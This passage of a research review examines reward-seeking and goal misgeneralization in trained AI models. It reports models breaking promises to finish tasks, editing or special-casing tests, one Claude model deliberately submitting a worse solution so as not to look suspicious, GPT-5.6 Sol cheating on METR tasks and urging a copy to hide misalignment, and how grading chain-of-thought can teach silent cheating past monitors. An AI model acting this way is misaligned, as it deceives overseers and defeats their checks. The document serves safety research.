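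The researchers then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. In an evaluation called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool and finish its task, but to get them it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

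| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. A second evaluation, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also gave a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

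The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the documents don't explain the dishonesty. The big change came when the model learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Perhaps the late checkpoint had already assumed that its grader rewarded finishing. In one transcript, it reasoned that its responses usually get graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise, and then broke it without telling the user.

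### How far to trust the gap

To test the method on models whose aims they already knew, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, every version sided with the party it was trained to please, and the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. On the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing version failed the test by leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users.

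Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provide a better test because the researchers who built the measurement had no part in training them. Redwood rewarded both models for passing unit tests without checking how they did it, and both learned to edit the test files. On comprehensions in short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 points for the other model, Kimi K2.5. Redwood separately had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

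These results suggest that, at least for gpt-oss-120b, training on hackable tests strengthened a broader tendency to follow the grader, beyond teaching a few tricks for cheating. The documents contained nothing about editing test files, and list comprehensions don't help a model cheat. A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't lead a model to change its coding style to suit a grader.

The main weakness is that the measurement alters the model. After the document training, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model did. It still satisfied an impossible test far more often than the original model (39% against 16%), by special-casing its answer. The researchers didn't compare the models before and after this training across a wide range of unrelated tasks.

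Nearly every rate also comes from a single finetuned copy. In an earlier experiment on a smaller model, five repeats of one setting ended within 4 points of each other, but the repeats shared more than 80% of their documents. Noise of that size is too small to explain a gap of 78 points. The researchers examined whether later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often, and found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the rise. Still, the evidence about reward-seeking during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the documents had not worked as intended.

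### Grader awareness in newer models

Højmark and colleagues collected several related findings about more recent models from the companies' system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks at release. Early in training, snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their answers accordingly. During testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

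Some of this awareness doesn't appear in what the models write. Anthropic monitored Opus 4.8's internal activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Researchers could distinguish environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't using Claude Fable 5's internal representations, and the difference between these representations grew over training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

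The drop in reward supports Matthew Gray in his dispute with Turner over whether a network would contain a weight on reward that training could increase. Fable 5 represents its grader, and this representation seems to have helped it earn reward, so training had something to strengthen. The experiment would be more convincing with evidence that the suppression didn't damage unrelated abilities.

A model may reason about how a grader is testing it and still do what the user asked instead of deferring to the grader. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues treat the Opus and Fable results as consistent with the trend in o3, but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

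### Approval as an end and as a means

None of this yet amounts to the reward optimizer that Turner predicts won't arise spontaneously, because the main experiments never made a model choose between reward and completing the task. In Broken Promises Coding, breaking the promise both finishes the task and satisfies the grader, so the model chooses between the task and honesty. The style tests don't require the model to give up the task either, since code with single quotation marks works just as well.

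One example from o3's training does fit the definition. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, and a single transcript can't show how reliably the model behaves this way. Turner's forecasts also require attempts to influence the reward signal itself, whereas a model that changes its coding style to suit a grader treats the grading as fixed.

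Even so, the study weakens Turner's broader position. He had known no reliable way to detect a system that chooses its actions because it expects reward. The grader gap is a partial test for such a system, and ordinary reinforcement learning made the gap larger. A developer who took Turner's essay as reassurance now has less reason to believe that training strengthens habits of doing the task rather than attention to the grader.

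The study can't show whether the model values the grader's approval in itself or uses it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Its definition covers both by design, and the researchers would see the same gap in either case. The difference matters most when nobody is grading, because a model that seeks approval only as protection has no reason to keep behaving well once the grader can no longer affect it.

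### Other aims that training could favour

Reward is also only one of several things that a system could pursue with much the same success in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups them under the name *fitness-seeking*. A fitness-seeker aims at being selected by the training process, or at something very close to that, such as high reward:

- A **reward-on-the-episode seeker** wants a high reward for its current attempt, including everything that shares the same reward. This is the usual idea of a reward-seeker.
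- A **return-on-the-action seeker** cares only about the rewards that follow its present action, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, as with the coding model, it behaves just like the first type.
- An **influence-seeker** wants to shape what the AI system does once people are using it, and will give up reward if a high score would get it removed.

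A *schemer*, by contrast, wants influence only as a means to a long-term goal. Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives, and warns that even a small long-term ambition could matter when acting on it barely reduces reward.

One proposed way to tell these aims apart is an "honest test", in which the developer truthfully offers the system full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated computer, and watches what it does. A system that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developer may then not release it. An influence-seeker or a schemer would decline the offer because accepting could expose it. An honest test could separate some of the motives that produce the same grader gap, but only if the system believes the offer. If developers train the system whenever it takes the reward,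 it may learn to distrust such offers, or the training may favour an influence-seeker that would have declined anyway.

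## What outcome-only training does to a model's reasoning

Much of the evidence about what models aim at comes from the text they write before they answer. An outcome reward doesn't score that text, but training still changes it, because it reinforces every token of a successful rollout equally. A well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025.

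### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text. Developers usually give such a model worked solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could find.

The reward was the sum of two equally weighted rules. The accuracy rule compared the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or ran the model's code against test cases. The format rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of tags, but didn't check the reasoning itself. The study later appeared in *Nature*. The Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the reward simply as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

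In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it began to check its own steps, go back, and try alternatives. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The model also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought.

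The reward didn't specify any of this, but DeepSeek influenced it in other ways. At step 8,200, it doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, so the higher limit may explain part of that change. Longer responses also contain more of most words, regardless of how the model reasons.

The starting model matters too. Its training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models and, according to Guo and colleagues, a significant amount of written-out reasoning. They say this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. The model could therefore probably already check its own work occasionally, and the outcome reward made checking common because it led to more correct answers.

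### The cost of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, differently. It began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning it added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

A chain of thought with 900 of its 1,000 words in the target language scores 0.9. The grader now checks the reasoning, but only to identify its language.

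To test whether this reward hurt performance, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, whereas the model trained with it kept to one language. The reward left performance at maths about the same and made coding slightly worse. Mixing languages may therefore have helped the model a little, although a slight difference in one small model is weak evidence.

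The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a little above R1-Zero, but 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics competition where R1-Zero had scored 88.1%. R1 was far better at following instructions about format, scoring 83.3% to R1-Zero's 46.6%. The two models' training differed in too many ways for these figures to show how much making the reasoning readable reduced accuracy by itself.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

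Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published an early comparison of outcome and process feedback, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For each version, human raters read 200 solutions with the right final answer and looked for wrong steps.

A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. But 19.8% of the reinforcement learning model's correct answers came with flawed reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the imitation model.

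Both error rates fell when each model wrote 96 solutions and a second model, trained to judge them, helped to choose one:

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards, starting from a few examples in the prompt | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitation, then final-answer rewards | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
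| Imitation, then rewards for correct steps | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The lower end of each range counts only errors that both raters found, and the upper end counts errors that either rater found. When trained with final-answer rewards and no imitation, the model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning on about 10% of all problems ($0.834 \times 0.124$). When trained with imitation and rewards for correct steps, it did so on about 3%.

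Uesato and colleagues conclude that low rates of flawed reasoning require feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitates such feedback. Their results also suggest that rewarding final answers preserved good reasoning where the model already had it. Two of the models in the table received final-answer rewards. The one that had first imitated human solutions had flawed reasoning in 3.7% of its right answers, and the other in 12.4%. This evidence is tentative because the ranges are wide and the researchers trained the two models somewhat differently.

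DeepSeek later changed what it graded in mathematics. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues) explained that a model can reach a correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". It reported that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious errors. Many theorems also have no final number to check.

To solve this, they trained a language model as a verifier that reads a whole proof and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. They first rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, but the original problem recurred because the verifier could get full reward for the right score while criticizing errors that weren't in the proof. They then trained another model to check the criticisms, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. By that model's ratings, the quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to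 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Provided that it follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model accurately admits its faults, and 0 if the model claims it is perfect. Shao and colleagues say they want to make the model "explicitly aware of its reward function" so that it can increase its reward through deliberate reasoning. This deliberately encourages something like the coding model's habit of thinking about its grader. Here it seems to have served the intended goal, since human experts gave the system 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate math competition.

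The verifier grades the proof the model submits, not the chain of thought that led to it, so the reward doesn't specify how the model should find the proof.

### When grading the steps backfires

Grading steps doesn't always improve reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on the same school problems. Their outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

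| Reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 18 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 27 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 10 |

The process reward produced more correct answers than the outcome reward. This makes sense for a weak model, because partly correct solutions still earn some of the process reward.

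In the paper's results, only 10 of the 45 solutions from the process-only model had valid reasoning, compared with 18 from the outcome-only model. This is the opposite of the abstract's claim that the process reward also led to more valid reasoning. The process-only model tended to write too many steps and to repeat and contradict itself. It had been rewarded for matching numbers one at a time, and a list of correct calculations needn't form a coherent argument.

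A difference of 8 solutions in 45 could be chance. The process-only model was rewarded for its share of matching steps, yet on these 45 problems that share was lower than the outcome-only model's, 64% against 77%. The sample could be unusual, or the measurement could be unreliable. The study is decent evidence that step rewards can help a small model find right answers, but not that they improve its reasoning.

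### The case for scoring only results

Outcome rewards are easier to produce than rewards for each step. A program can check the answer to a school math problem by comparing two numbers, but Uesato and colleagues had to hire people to find the first wrong step in each solution. They discarded about a fifth of those labels because of disagreement or ambiguous problems, which left 1,560 labeled solutions. They also trained a reward model to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human judgments of the steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though they warn that this result may be specific to their dataset.

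A sound verifier is also hard to exploit. A model has few ways to game a comparison between its number and the correct answer, but during training it can learn to exploit weaknesses in a learned judge of reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero for this reason. When they used one to make R1 more helpful, the reward scores rose while R1 got worse at programming problems. They limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

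A step grader can also penalize a good method that its designer didn't anticipate. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the reference solution adds them one by one, writing 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 55. A model that instead multiplies 10 by 11 and halves the result writes 110 and then 55. A grader like the one Palandye and colleagues used would match only the 55 and give the shorter solution half marks, while an outcome reward would give it full marks.

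These advantages make an outcome reward a sensible choice when only the answer matters and a program can check it reliably. They matter less for a tutor, whose pupils need correct steps, or for the coding model, because code that doesn't work can still pass the tests.

### A theorem about training data

Whether outcome rewards lead to orderly reasoning also depends on the tasks. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) proved this for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

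The task uses two chains of points, such as 3→1→6 and 5→2→4. The prompt lists all the links in an arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and the model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. If the starting point is 3, the answer is 6. The model writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

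Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve every version of this task in a single step, so the model has to write intermediate points, but the reward doesn't determine which ones. The model can follow the links forward, or it can move back and forth along the correct chain any number of times before reaching its end. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model of each kind that earns almost full reward.

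They prove that training leads to the direct route if enough of the examples are easy. Let $n$ be the length of each chain, and suppose that a share $c$ of the training examples start within some fixed number of steps from the end. Then after a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

each step the model writes follows the chain forward with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. This holds even for starting points farther from the end than any in training. But if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from its end, the model's behaviour hardly changes until the training time grows exponentially with $n$.

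A single random jump leaves the model with a 50% chance of a correct answer. Suppose the model jumps to a random point 30% of the time and otherwise moves forward. If it starts two steps from the end, it avoids any jump 49% of the time and gets the right answer by luck in half of the remaining cases, so it succeeds 74.5% of the time. Lowering its jump rate to 29% raises its success rate by about 0.7 percentage points, which training can detect. If it starts forty steps from the end, it almost always jumps at least once, so its success rate is almost exactly 50%, and the same improvement raises that rate by about one part in four million.

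The model in the theorem has one layer and no nonlinear activation. Training updates only some of its weights and follows exact gradients. The model begins with a slight preference for moving forward, which gives the direct route an early advantage that training amplifies. The proof requires the training examples to be either easy or hard, with none in between, although experiments succeeded without that restriction.

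A test on a real language model gave similar results. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, rewarding only the final answer and its format. The model solved 52.9% of new problems at the hardest level after training on that level alone, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of all levels. It still solved 91.6% when the mixture left out the hardest third of the levels. Training on very simple problems alone also failed. For a simpler version of the task with a single chain of variables, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the natural procedure of tracing the chain back and then calculating forward.

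The selection of bugs can therefore influence the coding model's reasoning as much as the verifier's wording does. A developer who removes the easy bugs because they seem uninformative might prevent the model from learning to diagnose the hard ones. The theorem's result that training favors efficient routes may not hold for large models, however. Guo and colleagues report that R1 still sometimes reasoned excessively about simple questions.

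### When the reward is a coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested how much of a model's improvement comes from the reward by giving it rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. The main result, as reported in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, was that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 competition problems by 21.4 percentage points. That is almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

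The gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The review describes three competing explanations.

One explanation is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has. With random rewards, updates that raise a token's probability should cancel those that lower it. But suppose clipping stops a token's contribution once its probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping therefore sometimes blocks updates that make likely tokens less likely, but never those that make them more likely, so the model becomes more confident in what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may suit these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes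 that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices.

Another explanation is contamination: the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.60% of the set, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated set, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random updates may therefore have helped the model recall answers without improving its reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination.

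The remaining explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the model. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

Newer experiments with OLMo-2 suggest that the prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on "questions" made of randomly chosen tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the gibberish came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper proposes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce. The training questions contained no mathematics to memorize, but the models could still have seen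 the test problems during pretraining.

The contamination figures are a good reason not to interpret the 21.4 points as better reasoning. Even so, a developer who sees the coding model's scores rise shouldn't assume that the model learned something from the verifier. A second training run with random rewards would show how much of the rise depended on the verifier being right.

### One set of attempts, three results

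In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, had trouble interpreting a different kind of score. It wanted to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, Transformer reports in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

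The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on how it scores such attempts:

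| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate at least 24-fold, from a day and a half of human work to nearly seven working weeks. The estimates all use the same attempts, so a verifier that checked only whether the final result was acceptable would produce only the highest one.

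These tests were run after training, so they don't show which rewards, if any, led GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. METR adds that the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But if a developer trained a model on such tasks and scored only the results, the reward would reinforce the cheating, which could then spread to other tasks.

### Why developers leave the chain of thought ungraded

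A developer could try to catch cheating by having a monitor read the chain of thought, where a model often states its plans openly. The developer could also subtract reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat, but OpenAI states in *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors remain useful.

In the toy model of the coding model's strategies, suppose an honest fix passes the tests 80% of the time and special-casing them always passes. The model writes that it is special-casing in some rollouts and leaves this out in others. Both versions earn an average reward of 1, but the open version starts out more common if the model usually states its plans.

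Now suppose the developer gives no reward to any rollout in which the model writes that it is special-casing. The open version earns 0, the honest fix still earns 0.8, and the silent version still earns 1. With fixed strategies and exact gradients, training converges to silent cheating alone. If the developer had instead used the monitor only to find such rollouts and then repaired the tests, the reward would not have favored silence in this way.

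The example assumes that the monitor reads only the reasoning. If the monitor could also recognize special-casing in the submitted code, the model could not hide it by leaving it out of the reasoning. The danger is greatest where actions are hard to judge without the model's account of them, which is also where a developer most needs that account.

OpenAI didn't always follow its own policy. It found that graders had seen the chain of thought during a limited part of some released models' training. OpenAI corrected the rewards and reports no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with that analysis. The result is reassuring about limited, accidental grading, but it doesn't show that deliberate, sustained grading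 would be harmless.

DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but based its safety reward on the whole response, including the chain of thought. The safety reward may discourage harmful text in the reasoning, but by the logic of the example it could also teach a model not to write down incriminating plans.

Leaving a chain of thought ungraded removes one direct incentive to hide things, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. An outcome reward still changes the reasoning, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages shows. Anthropic also found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 that didn't appear in its text.

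METR counts OpenAI's restraint among its good safety practices, and finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release test can distinguish a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that hides its misbehavior better, because making that distinction requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

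## Experiments that hold the reward fixed and compare what is learned

Researchers who control training can learn more about a system's aims than testers who see only the finished model. They can train two systems with the same reward but one other difference, then observe both in situations that training didn't cover. If the reward function alone determined the learned goal, both systems would still pursue the same goal.

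### A coin that never moved

The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin comes from an experiment of this kind. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The player starts on the far left and has to avoid fatal obstacles. It is rewarded for collecting the coin, which is what the designers wanted it to do.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) always gave a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, and varied only the coin's position in the training levels. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels went for it far more reliably than agents trained with it always at the right-hand end. Placing it at random in more levels made agents more reliable still.

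Those few levels barely affect the average reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the standard way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, so an agent that never missed would succeed about 41 percentage points more often in those levels. If such levels make up 2% of training, the perfect agent's overall success rate is only about 0.8 points higher. Small but regular differences in reward can evidently change what an agent learns, as Finnveden argued against Turner.

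An agent that ignores the coin can still reach a rate of 59%, because running right often takes it into the coin. The baseline agent in *CoinRun* collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with ten training runs and made the coin invisible in some tests. The agents' average reward hardly changed, so they had probably been hitting the coin by accident. But agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it wherever it was placed.

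Moving the coin changes the training objective but not the reward function. With the original levels, neither one determined what the agent would learn, so that depended on the learning algorithm. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that used a different algorithm, trained on the original levels, and kept learning in the new ones without receiving any reward there. This agent turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

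### What the agent was running toward

The standard agent may have learned to reach the end of the level, to go to the wall behind the coin, or just to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested whether it was heading for the wall by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" fits better than "go to the wall".

The agent's value estimates did not match its behaviour. Its training method, PPO, uses a critic to estimate future reward and an actor to choose moves. The critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to its estimates. The actor ran past those positions. So even in this small system, a researcher could not read a single learned goal off either part.

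In another test, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. The reward had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Rewarding useful intermediate steps invites this kind of mistake, but the agent made it here without any reward for collecting keys.

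### A correct reward and a competent failure

Researchers call these failures *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that walks into a wall has failed differently, because it has lost the skill.

Langosco and colleagues make the difference precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward. The other is that it is a "device", with a fixed rule for responding to whatever it observes. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

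$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where each side is the probability of the path under one explanation, averaged over the possible rewards or rules. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. But the researchers generated those paths themselves, and the calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal therefore rests on less formal evidence, such as the permeable wall.

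Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. Its behaviour must fit some goal other than the intended one, and the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal, perhaps after a little extra training.

In their most striking example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following despite the penalties and scored worse than a policy that moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Botvinick's recurrent network did learn to use its past rewards, but those were its only evidence about the levers, whereas this agent's partner had usually been a better guide than its rewards.

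In another of their games, agents earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster, whatever the length of the game. Shields protected them but earned nothing. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so they concentrated on collecting shields. In games of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and got fewer apples than agents trained on the longer games. Training on games of 100 steps was enough to remove the problem.

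Researchers designed most of these failures as demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues say these demonstrations provide little information about how common the problem is. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because its developers hadn't built it to fail. These game-playing agents also learned from scratch, unlike language models.

### The same questions with a different label

Barzdukas and colleagues ran the experiment on language models, using the mixtures of behaviour patterns mentioned earlier. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

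The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. When they trained it on questions labelled B instead, it came to answer as Bob.

The two runs used the same starting model, the same kind of question and the same rule for rewarding answers, and differed only in a label. Yet each run destroyed the useful behaviour that the other strengthened. The model still had the knowledge it needed, because it could answer the same questions under the other label.

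Another of their experiments is closer to the earlier case of two strategies with equal rewards. Each question was dated with a year, and the starting model mixed three patterns it had learned by imitating transcripts. In 80% of the transcripts, the pattern was to answer questions dated up to 2024 and refse later ones. The cutoff was 2025 in another 15% and 2026 in the remaining 5%. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions dated 2025. The 2025 and 2026 patterns both answer those questions, so the reward did not favour either.

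After this training, the model used the 2025 pattern 81% of the time, more than four times as often as the 2026 pattern. In the transcripts, the 2025 pattern was three times as common. Its head start therefore persisted and may have grown slightly, as the mathematics predicts. The change is too small to be strong evidence of growth, because the mixture just after imitation may not have matched the transcripts exactly. A developer who had checked only questions from 2025 would not have seen that the model mostly refused those from 2026.

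A second round of training, on questions dated 2026, made the 2026 pattern dominant at 96%. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 stayed at zero, but the setup guaranteed this because none of the three patterns included answering them.

The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the whole study. The researchers taught the model which labels to refuse before any reinforcement learning, and in most experiments they had it name the character that was answering. They got similar results with larger models, with two sets of questions in place of labels, and with English and Chinese reasoning in place of names, but found it hard to make all of these changes at once. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among patterns a model already has, but not that ordinary pretraining produces patterns this cleanly separated.

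### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

A more realistic worry for the coding model is that the reward might reinforce thoughts about cheating even when it never rewards cheating. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025).

Researchers gave a model coding problems with a prompt that encouraged it to special-case the tests. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, chose honest solutions where they could, and removed any cheating that remained. Then they deleted the encouragement from the prompt and trained the model to reproduce the honest attempts, including the reasoning before each answer. The model cheated more afterwards, even on problems of the same kind.

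This training used imitation rather than a policy gradient, but a policy gradient without a baseline would reinforce the same attempts if honest attempts received a reward of 1 and cheating attempts received 0.

The reasoning in the training data probably explains the result. In a comment on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal reported that half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. The filter had checked only the final code, so training strengthened these thoughts along with the honest answers. One commenter noted that the thoughts didn't help get a response into the training data, and that the model learned them as a reflex.

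Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some cheating. The language model that filtered the data overlooked two or three special-cased solutions, which Azarbal found by hand and removed. With only 146 examples, she could check many of them herself. She had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where identifying cheating didn't require a judge.

A model can also pick up traits from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text doesn't seem to express them. To check whether that was happening here, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest attempts. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. For every model, deleting the encouragement led to more cheating than leaving it in during training, so the effect wasn't limited to copies.

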